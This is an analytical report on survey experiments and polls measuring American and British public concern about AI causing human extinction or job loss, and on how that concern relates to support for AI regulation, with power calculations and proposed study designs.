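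The dates had little effect. Together, the three groups that read a date were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any policy. Individually, only the group that read 2060 was significantly more concerned than the control group. Nearer dates generally raised neither concern nor policy support.

That last result is odd, because a 40-year-old participant would be 76 in 2060 and probably retired. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. The result could also be due to chance. With 610 people per group, a difference in a yes/no answer has to exceed about 5.6 percentage points to be significant. If the 2060 date raised the share of worried people by 6 points and the 2026 date raised it by 4, only the first increase would be significant, even though the two groups differed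 by 2 points.

Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Menon and Zhang also connect their result to research on making risks feel closer, much of it about climate change. Seeing climate change as nearer and more local has not reliably increased people's support for climate policy, although campaigners had hoped it would lead them to demand more action.

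Timing did have an effect in an experiment Choi published in 2023. People saw more risk in AI, but not more benefit, when they read that its effects would come in the near future instead of the distant future. A nearer date may make AI seem riskier without changing what people want the government to do.

### What the null result can rule out

Menon and Zhang's finding on policy is a null result, meaning that they found no statistically significant difference. That doesn't show that the difference is zero. For a yes/no question with about 50% support, the smallest true effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is

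d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of people in each group. With n = 610, d is 8 points. If reading 2030 instead of 2060 really raised support for retraining by 5 points, an experiment of this size would miss it more often than not. A rating scale can detect somewhat smaller shifts than a yes/no question. Combining the three groups that read a date also helps, because comparing 1,830 people with 610 brings d down to 6.5 points. This may help explain why the combined groups showed a rise in concern when the 2026 and 2030 groups, taken separately, did not.

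A bigger limitation is that the texts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen. Readers thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about it as "stubborn". If people don't accept the earlier date, the experiment can't show how accepting it would affect their views. Suppose that expecting mass job losses 30 years earlier would raise a person's support for a basic income by 20 points. If reading a prediction of 2030 instead of 2060 brings the average forecast forward by only three years, support should rise by about 2 points. An experiment with 610 people per group would detect a rise that small only about one time in ten.

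The study is good evidence that telling people a date has little effect, but weak evidence about how believing that date would affect them. Opinions may be easier to change now than in March 2024, when few people had seen AI do much of a professional's work.

Some of the policies could also become less attractive as the date gets closer. Retraining takes years, so a person who expects machines to take most jobs by 2026 might reasonably think it pointless. Others might want it more urgently, and the two reactions would partly cancel out. For extinction, a basic income would be useless afterward, so the relevant policies would be those that prevent it, such as limits on the most powerful AI systems. Menon and Zhang's result doesn't show how a nearer date would affect support for those.

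### Stories about extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another five about immediate risks, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

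In their first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They realised that this "capability" question might mix likelihood with impact, so in May they introduced separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

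In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a 1-to-5 scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a 1-to-10 scale in the third study, it rose by 0.31, a smaller share of the scale, and the increase was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The correction allows for this by raising each p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

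The table shows how the same stories affected ratings of immediate harms. Corrected p-values are in brackets, and only those below 0.05 count as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study to measure it | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 | Not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
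| Impact, 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If extinction stories crowded out other worries, these numbers should be negative. Only one is negative, and that result disappeared in the larger third study. The one significant result is positive, which indicates more concern about present harms.

However, ratings don't force people to choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger 9 out of 10 but have time to campaign about only one. Governments and funders also have limited attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. The result is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals, but it leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' priorities.

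The third study also found that people rate likelihood and severity differently. They thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones, but rated the impact of both about the same. A single feeling of dread would not produce that pattern. But if the impact ratings reflected severity alone, an existential catastrophe should have scored well above biased software. Perhaps most of the ratings were near the top of the scale, or people rated an event's impact lower because they doubted it would happen, as Zhang and Dafoe suspected in their 2018 survey.

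The headlines can't show whether likelihood and severity influence each other, because a story about AI destroying humanity conveys both that this could happen and how terrible it would be. The control group also read nothing about AI, so some of the difference between the groups may come from having just thought about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, used a better comparison by randomly assigning each expert to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

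### Articles and speeches about AI's effects on society

Longer texts can change people's views of AI substantially. In May 2024 another team gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the dangers of AI, while a control group read only a one-sentence definition. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On a scale from 1 to 7, the positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects in these areas by 0.40 and the negative one lowered them by 0.80.

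The negative article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 on a 7-point scale, about a quarter as much as it changed people's expectations, and the positive article didn't significantly lower it. Many people may have already rated regulation as important, leaving little room for an increase.

The researchers' screening for careless participants may have distorted these results. They ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the positive article and 877 who read the negative one. If the groups started out equal, more than a third of the people assigned to an article are missing from the final sample. Those who remained were presumably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, so reading an article wasn't the only difference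 between the groups.

Short messages have had weaker effects, even when they mention extinction. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, one group read a sentence about the dangers of AI, including that it "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such message.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They showed people a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. A control group read no statement. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

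In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene. The table shows how many percentage points each statement moved that figure and two others.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

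Unlike in Menon and Zhang's experiment, a message about AI here affected what people wanted from politicians, but the effect was on a general question about intervening. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts, whether they praised AI or criticised it. However, people who read the pessimistic statement were more in favour of taxing robots than people who read the optimistic one. A message may therefore convince people that someone should do something about AI without making them favour a basic income or retraining, which is consistent with Menon and Zhang's null result. Menon and Zhang also varied only the date, whereas these statements differed on whether AI's effects would be good or bad.

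Demand for intervention changed, but participants' estimates of their own risk didn't differ significantly between groups. At the end of the survey, they estimated the chance that they would lose their job to AI or automation within five years. Support for intervention may therefore rise after a frightening speech even if people don't see the danger to themselves as more probable. They could still have changed their minds about the risk to other workers.

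When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed on intervention or on any specific policy. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, which may have weakened the statements' effects. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions about AI, but only around 3% did.

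Optimistic messages sometimes reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found this in an experiment with 2,142 Americans who read about AI's effects on the environment.

Other message tests vary the explanation of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) uses survey experiments, focus groups and interviews to recommend explanations, metaphors, issues and values. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two experiments in Germany that compared messages about AI's risks with messages about progress, delivered by an article or a chatbot. Such tests can help a campaigner choose a message, but a metaphor might make AI seem more dangerous by making a disaster seem more likely, nearer in time or more severe. A test has to measure each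 of these to show which one changed.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares is one of the few studies to measure beliefs about extinction before and after people hear a detailed argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both to draw out his case and to raise counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

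Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but a few people can move a median that far, and the average rose by only 6.4 points.

People who knew little about the subject changed most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
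|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers most likely raised their estimates faster because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. A lower starting point doesn't explain the difference, since the groups gave similar estimates before the talk. The fall in experts' estimates comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

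Kestin and Soares calculate that the changes are 3,734 times as probable if people tended to move upwards as they are if movements in either direction were equally likely. The figure comes from the 35 people who moved:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,734

This is strong evidence that answers rose, but it doesn't show why. Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same question twice, or of sitting in a room where a speaker has just told everyone they may die. Some people may have given a higher number to be polite, although the survey was anonymous. The two people on stage also wrote the survey, and one of them was there to argue that the risk is high.

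The results are hard to generalise because the audience chose to come and nearly all of them already thought the risk should be a global priority. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those couldn't be matched to a second one. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the matched results overstate its effect.

People answering the question had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so an attendee who left more hopeful that governments would step in could not express that hope in their estimate.

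An organiser could run a better test with almost no extra effort by randomly assigning half the audience to answer before the talk and the other half afterwards. Nobody would answer twice, and the first half would serve as a control group for the second. This wouldn't remove the social pressure, so the organiser would also need to contact people a few weeks later and, ideally, invite some randomly chosen applicants to a different talk.

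### Varying chance, date and death toll independently

None of these experiments varies the chance, date and death toll of an AI catastrophe separately. A factorial experiment, which uses every combination of several changes, could do this with eight versions of one short text. Each version would report the view of a hypothetical panel of experts:

- The chance that AI causes a global disaster within the next hundred years is 1% or 20%.
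- If the disaster happens, it will probably be around 2030 or around 2100.
- It will kill about a tenth of humanity or everyone.

The text has to give the chance of catastrophe over the whole century separately from the date. If one version gave "a 20% chance by 2030" and another "a 20% chance by 2100", the version with the nearer date would also imply a higher risk over the century.

After reading, all participants would answer the same questions about their own beliefs. They would estimate the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a hundred years, say when this would most likely happen if it did, and rate how bad an AI disaster would be. The likelihood question has to be about a fixed event that covers both death tolls, because otherwise people who read about extinction would be judging a different and presumably rarer event than people who read about a tenth of humanity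 dying. Finally, participants would say whether they support a particular law, such as one requiring government approval for the most powerful AI systems.

| What changes in the text | Expected answers without spillover | Expected answers with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rises from 1% to 20% | Higher likelihood, same date and severity | Higher likelihood, earlier date, greater severity |
| Date moves from 2100 to 2030 | Earlier date, same likelihood and severity | Earlier date, higher likelihood, greater severity |
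| Death toll rises from a tenth of humanity to everyone | Greater severity, same likelihood and date | Greater severity, higher likelihood, earlier date |

Policy support could rise in every row, with or without spillover. Suppose the higher death toll raises support for the law by 6 points and raises the share of people who put the likelihood at 10% or more by 4 points. Suppose also that the higher stated chance raises that share by 20 points and support for the law by 10, or half a point of support for each point in the share. Then about 2 of the 6 points came from people thinking the disaster more likely, and the other 4 from the disaster being worse. This calculation assumes that the stated chance affects support only through people's own estimates of likelihood. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the stated chance also changes the other two judgements.

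Some changes that look like spillover would be sensible inferences. A person who reads that everyone will die might picture a superhuman machine, while a person who reads that a tenth will die might picture terrorists using AI to make a virus. The two groups would then be judging different causes as well as different death tolls, so the experiment would lack what Allan Dafoe, Zhang and Devin Caughey call "information equivalence" in their 2018 paper on survey experiments. Describing the same cause in all eight versions would help, as would asking people afterwards what they had imagined.

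The experiment also needs to check that people accept what they read. If those who read "20%" give nearly the same probability estimates as those who read "1%", the experiment has the same weakness as Menon and Zhang's, and a lack of spillover means little. A ninth group could read about AI with no mention of a catastrophe, which would show how far each version moves people from their usual views.

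### How many people it would take

For a yes/no answer near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d requires

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people on each side of the comparison. With d = 0.05, n is about 1,570. Each comparison can use the whole sample, because half of all participants read "1%" and half read "20%", whatever date and death toll they saw. The eight versions therefore need about 3,140 people between them, or 392 each. Three separate experiments, one for each element, would need about 9,400. (The 770 people per half in the wording experiment proposed above would keep the margin of error at 5 points, but would detect a true 5-point effect only half the time.)

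Weighting with a design effect of 1.67 would raise the required sample to about 5,200 people. Testing all six possible spillovers in the table also makes a false alarm more likely. Dividing the 5% threshold by six would correct for this, but would require about 4,800 people before weighting. Spillovers may also be small, and detecting one of 2 points instead of 5 takes about six times as many people, or nearly 20,000 in total.

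With a sample of 3,140, the margin of error for each comparison would be about 3.5 points. An estimate of zero would still be informative, because it would make any spillover larger than that unlikely.

The same data could show whether people combine chance and death toll in the way that expected deaths would suggest. With 8.2 billion people alive, the four combinations imply:

| | A tenth of humanity dies | Everyone dies |
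|---|---|---|
| 1% chance | 8.2 million expected deaths | 82 million |
| 20% chance | 164 million | 1.64 billion |

Someone who judged by expected deaths would be more concerned about a 20% chance of losing a tenth of humanity than about a 1% chance of losing everyone. The 1% risk would concern them more if they neglected probability. Raising the chance adds ten times as many expected deaths when everyone would die as when a tenth would, so it might increase support for the law more in the groups told everyone would die. But testing for that difference takes four times the sample needed to test the effect of a single change, or about 12,500 people for a 5-point difference.

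Researchers should also survey participants again after a month or two, because the effects that Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then. Their second survey had 26% as many participants as the first. If the same share came back, an experiment would need to start with about 12,000 people to end with 3,140.

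## Judging whether opinion has changed since 2023

About as many Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity in spring 2026 as in April 2023, although the share had fallen by ten percentage points in between. By September 2026, concern had risen sharply among liberals but not among conservatives. Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question more than once, as YouGov did for both findings.

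### Why the question has to stay the same

When two polls use different wording, the gap between their totals mixes any change in opinion with the effect of the wording. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on* provides an example. In early 2026, 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Within weeks, YouGov asked about artificial intelligence instead, and 48% of Republicans were concerned. The new wording and sampling error are more likely explanations for the 11-point difference than a real increase of that size in about a month, so a chart joining the two figures would be misleading.

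Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare. It names two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources, one on job automation and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but neither is about catastrophe.

### YouGov's question, 2023 to 2026

The longest series on extinction comes from a question about how concerned people are that AI could cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The first answers appear in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov asked again that November. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports YouGov's result from late 2024. YouGov (2025) gives two more results, and the spring 2026 poll adds another.

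| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Later in April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | US public | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
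| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

To judge whether two polls really differ, we can combine their margins of error, m₁ and m₂, into a margin for the difference:

√(m₁² + m₂²)

The spring 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points. If the late 2024 poll had the same margin, the difference between the two polls has a margin of 5.4 points, so the rise from 36% to 45% is probably real. The fall from 43% to 36% during 2024 also looks too large to be chance, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and spring 2026 looks small enough to be.

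Whether opinion appears to have changed therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Concern rose by a quarter in the 16 months after December 2024, but has not changed overall since April 2023. The April 2023 level may have been unusually high, since YouGov asked its first question less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development.

The share of people answering "not sure" rose from 13% in the first sample to 18% in spring 2026, which complicates the comparison. Among people who gave an opinion, about 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% that November and 54% in spring 2026. So even without the "not sure" answers, concern fell and then returned to about its starting level.

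The wording of the question changed only slightly, from "AI" to "artificial intelligence (AI)", but the questions around it changed more. In spring 2026 it came last of the 30 questions that YouGov published, after items on deepfakes, harmful weapons and the military's use of deadly force. Those earlier questions could have made people more worried, or tired. But YouGov's two polls in April 2023 asked the question among different items and got the same total, which suggests that order matters little here.

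The polls also differed in whether they sampled all adults or only citizens. If 8% of adults were noncitizens, and they were 20 points more worried than citizens, leaving them out would lower the overall figure by only 1.6 points. That is far too little to explain the drop to 36%, and Nanji describes the poll that found 36% as covering adults.

### What a steady total can hide

Overall concern can stay the same while groups move in opposite directions, and age is the clearest example here. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%, so the gap had shrunk from 30 points to one.

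Only 282 people under 30 and 209 people aged 65 and over answered the question in 2026, so the margins of error are roughly seven and nine points after weighting. If the 2023 groups had about 200 people each, a change would need to exceed about 12 points to stand out from sampling error. Both changes do, by five points in the younger group and two in the older. I would want another poll before relying on the rise among older people.

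YouGov found that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about ten points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 19-point rise. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to show a real change.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the national total in September. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), about 27% of adults were liberal and 31% conservative. Those two groups contribute 0.27 × 61 + 0.31 × 44, or about 30 points. If concern among everyone else was between 44% and 61%, the total was between 49% and 56%. That would be the highest in the series, but the estimate depends on moderates, who could have been more worried than liberals or less worried than conservatives.

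### Why liberals may have become more worried

Part of the liberal increase probably happened before September. In spring 2026, 52% of Democrats were already concerned, ten points higher than the share of liberals in 2023, although the two groups only partly overlap.

Answers to other YouGov questions suggest that Democrats became more negative about AI between August 2025 and spring 2026. In August, 34% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans felt negative about AI. By spring, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected its effects on society to be negative. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but Democrats went from less negative than Republicans to more negative.

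In the August poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. This doesn't necessarily mean Republicans were more worried about AI, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for other causes. Supporters of Britain's other parties also had fewer choices left in the open-ended survey described earlier.

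One possible reason for the turn is resentment of technology companies and their owners. *Doomerism is Driving the Left Toward Socialism* (2026), on the conservative opinion site Hot Air, links dislike of AI to dislike of billionaires. It cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed a data center in their area, but people can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills. To test the idea, a pollster would have to ask the same people about billionaires and about the risk of human extinction from AI.

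Partisan leadership is another possible explanation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, and President Trump dismissed fears of extinction the following week. People often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In spring the parties were only four points apart on extinction, but a general question about risk might have divided them more even then. Conservatives' concern about extinction was also almost the same in September as in 2023, whereas we might expect a clear fall if they were simply following Trump.

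The group who call themselves liberal may also have changed. Suppose 42 of 100 liberals were worried in 2023, and 20 worried moderates then began calling themselves liberal. The share of worried liberals would rise to 62 out of 120, or 52%, without anyone changing their mind about AI. A very large number of people would have had to change labels to produce the whole increase, but only interviewing the same people again can rule out a smaller shift.

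### Which belief moved?

YouGov's series measures concern, so a rise could mean that people think a disaster is more likely, closer or more severe. It could also mean that they have come to dislike AI. Expectations about AI's effects on society changed in a similar way to concern about extinction.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect negative effects on society | 34% | 40% | 47% | 46% |
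| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |

Four polls can't establish much, but a more negative view of AI in general would explain both rows without any change in how probable people think extinction is. It may also be that people expected bad effects because they had begun to fear a catastrophe.

Worry about work, by contrast, barely changed. The share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. If people had simply become more willing to tell YouGov that they worry about AI, this figure should have risen too. The change in opinion therefore seems more specific than a rise in general worry, though people may judge their own jobs on different evidence.

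The LEAP panel is a better measure of change because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question twice. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, participants estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10.

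| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Asking the same people removes much of the noise that comes from drawing a new sample. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, n the number of people and ρ the correlation between a person's two answers, the standard error of the change is

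σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

When two surveys use separate samples, the correlation between their answers, ρ, is zero. If a panel of the same size answers both surveys and ρ is 0.75, the standard error of the estimated change is half as large. A pollster using separate samples would need four times as many people in each to match it.

A panel also shows individual changes that can cancel out in an average. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% (about 40 people) raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% (about 29) lowered it by as much.

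The public's expectations barely changed over those nine months. Concern in YouGov's series was also nearly flat, going from 43% in June 2025 to 45% the next spring. The two questions measure different things, though. Silver's scale ranks the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so a level 10 technology could end disease or end humanity. Superforecasters raised their estimates most, but that isn't evidence of growing fear, because 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the US over twenty years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

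### The warnings of September 2026

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, gives dates for the warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave the estimate quoted earlier, a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably do what people intend.

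Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the call. Coxon told the BBC the same day that disaster could come within two years in the worst case, or within six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. Trump had said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and was worried about the US losing the AI race. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising the alarm, and soon afterwards he called the fears a hoax.

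By 15 September, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) was describing fears of AI wiping out humanity as "surging". Politico conducted its interviews from 13 to 15 September, CBS News published its poll on 18 September, and the Quinnipiac University Poll followed on 30 September. SmarterArticles concluded from Politico's 63% figure that "the belief rose on cue".

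That conclusion requires an earlier answer to the same question. The effect of the warnings is the difference between what people said afterwards and what they would have said without them. The warnings added 13 points if 50% would have seen at least a moderate risk anyway, but nothing if 63% would have. Politico's September interviews are consistent with both possibilities. Yahoo/YouGov's 53% from October 2025 can't serve as the earlier answer because that poll used a different question.

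Some pollsters asked about AI both before and after the warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published an AI poll on 30 March, but the repeated question discussed earlier was about harm in daily life, not extinction. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,064 adults on AI from 13 to 15 May, so any question they repeated in September would also have been asked before and after the warnings.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (22 September 2026) likewise implies a comparison with earlier polls. But general anxiety about AI could reach a record because of worries about jobs or electricity prices.

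Even two matched polls, if taken months apart, could not show for certain that the warnings changed opinion. In YouGov's series, concern about extinction rose by six points between March and June 2025, long before Coxon resigned, so a similar rise between May and September 2026 could have happened without the warnings.

News coverage doesn't always change what people think about. During the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when the media were again full of warnings, 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes the results as essentially unchanged from its previous poll. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the new warnings, but the rise was measured against an earlier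 poll and could have begun well before that week.

A poll that was already under way when Coxon resigned on 8 September could give a better answer. The pollster could compare people interviewed in the days before the resignation with those interviewed in the days after, since neither group knew it was coming. People who respond quickly may differ from those who respond late, so the pollster should check that the two groups match on age, politics and use of AI.

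Existing panels could help too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 of the same adults in February–March and again in June–July 2026, both times before the warnings. Suppose it asked them the same question a third time in the autumn, about four months after the second interview. If Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the shares giving a particular answer each time, then

(Y₃ − Y₂) − (Y₂ − Y₁)

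is the change after the warnings, less the drift that was already under way. If concern had gone from 40% to 43% to 52%, for example, the estimate would be six points instead of nine. Anything else that happened between the last two interviews would still count towards those six points. And because Hubinger's warning gave a probability, a deadline and a death toll all at once, the panel would need separate questions about each to show which of them people had taken in.

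## How these beliefs relate to support for regulation

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, including many who don't expect it to cause a catastrophe. How strict they want the rules to be depends heavily on the options a pollster offers. Hardly any named AI as the reason for their vote in the November 2026 midterm elections.

### How much regulation people want

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News reported the same month that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

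AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on nearly the same days as Quinnipiac. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. The 64% is 13 points below the 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop or slow down. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Some people probably think the current pace is about right but would still accept a delay for safety.

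The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, got similar results in its survey a year earlier. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% wanted an immediate pause until companies prove the technology safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. Since 73 and 64 add up to 137, at least 37% must have favoured both heavy regulation and a pause. Respondents had just read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, which may have made a pause seem more urgent.

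Gallup found that 97% of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules, the highest figure for public support. This figure is of limited use to legislators because it includes people who would be satisfied with rules that AI companies wrote for themselves.

### How firm the support is

In April 2023, YouGov tested whether arguments change support for a pause by randomly giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of a question about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

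| What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| An open letter from technology leaders citing "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, and critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened useful research | 60% | 20% |

Most people supported a pause even without reading about the technology leaders' fears, so the letter didn't create the majority. But only about 333 people read each version, so the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 7.4 points. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of four or five points.

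Support differed more between polls than between wordings. YouGov had asked the version that mentioned only the letter in a much larger poll a few days earlier, and 69% supported a pause. That was eight points more than in the experiment, too large a gap to be chance. Respondents in the experiment had already answered questions about human extinction, but if those questions had any effect, they should have raised support. Perhaps some people had backed the pause because the letter was in the news, and quickly lost interest.

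None of YouGov's versions of the question offered an alternative policy to a pause. The AI Policy Institute, which has promoted AI regulation, made people choose between policies in a June 2026 survey (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in online panels.

| Choice between A and B | A | B | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mandatory safety standards; B: no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
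| A: mandatory safety standards; B: a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A: a ban on systems more powerful than today's; B: no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A: required government review; B: voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| A: government-led standards; B: company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The ban, which would last until research proved more powerful systems safe, won 63% support against no regulation but only 21% against mandatory standards. These results fit together if we assume that people answered consistently and that nobody ranked standards, the middle option, last. The 21% who preferred a ban to standards must then have ranked the ban first, so they were also among the 63% who preferred it to no regulation. The other 42% wanted standards most but would take a ban over no regulation. Similarly, 17% preferred no regulation to a ban and 8%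 preferred it to standards, which leaves 9% who wanted standards most but would take no regulation over a ban.

| Order of preference | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Ban, standards, no regulation | 21% |
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 42% |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 9% |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 8% |
| Unsure about at least one choice | 20% |

This helps explain why other polls disagree about stopping AI. The Future of Life Institute's 64% for a pause is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation. Quinnipiac's 30% is closer to the 21% who preferred a ban to standards, because its respondents could choose to slow down instead. A campaigner and an opponent may therefore both be citing accurate polls when one says that most Americans would halt AI and the other says that few would.

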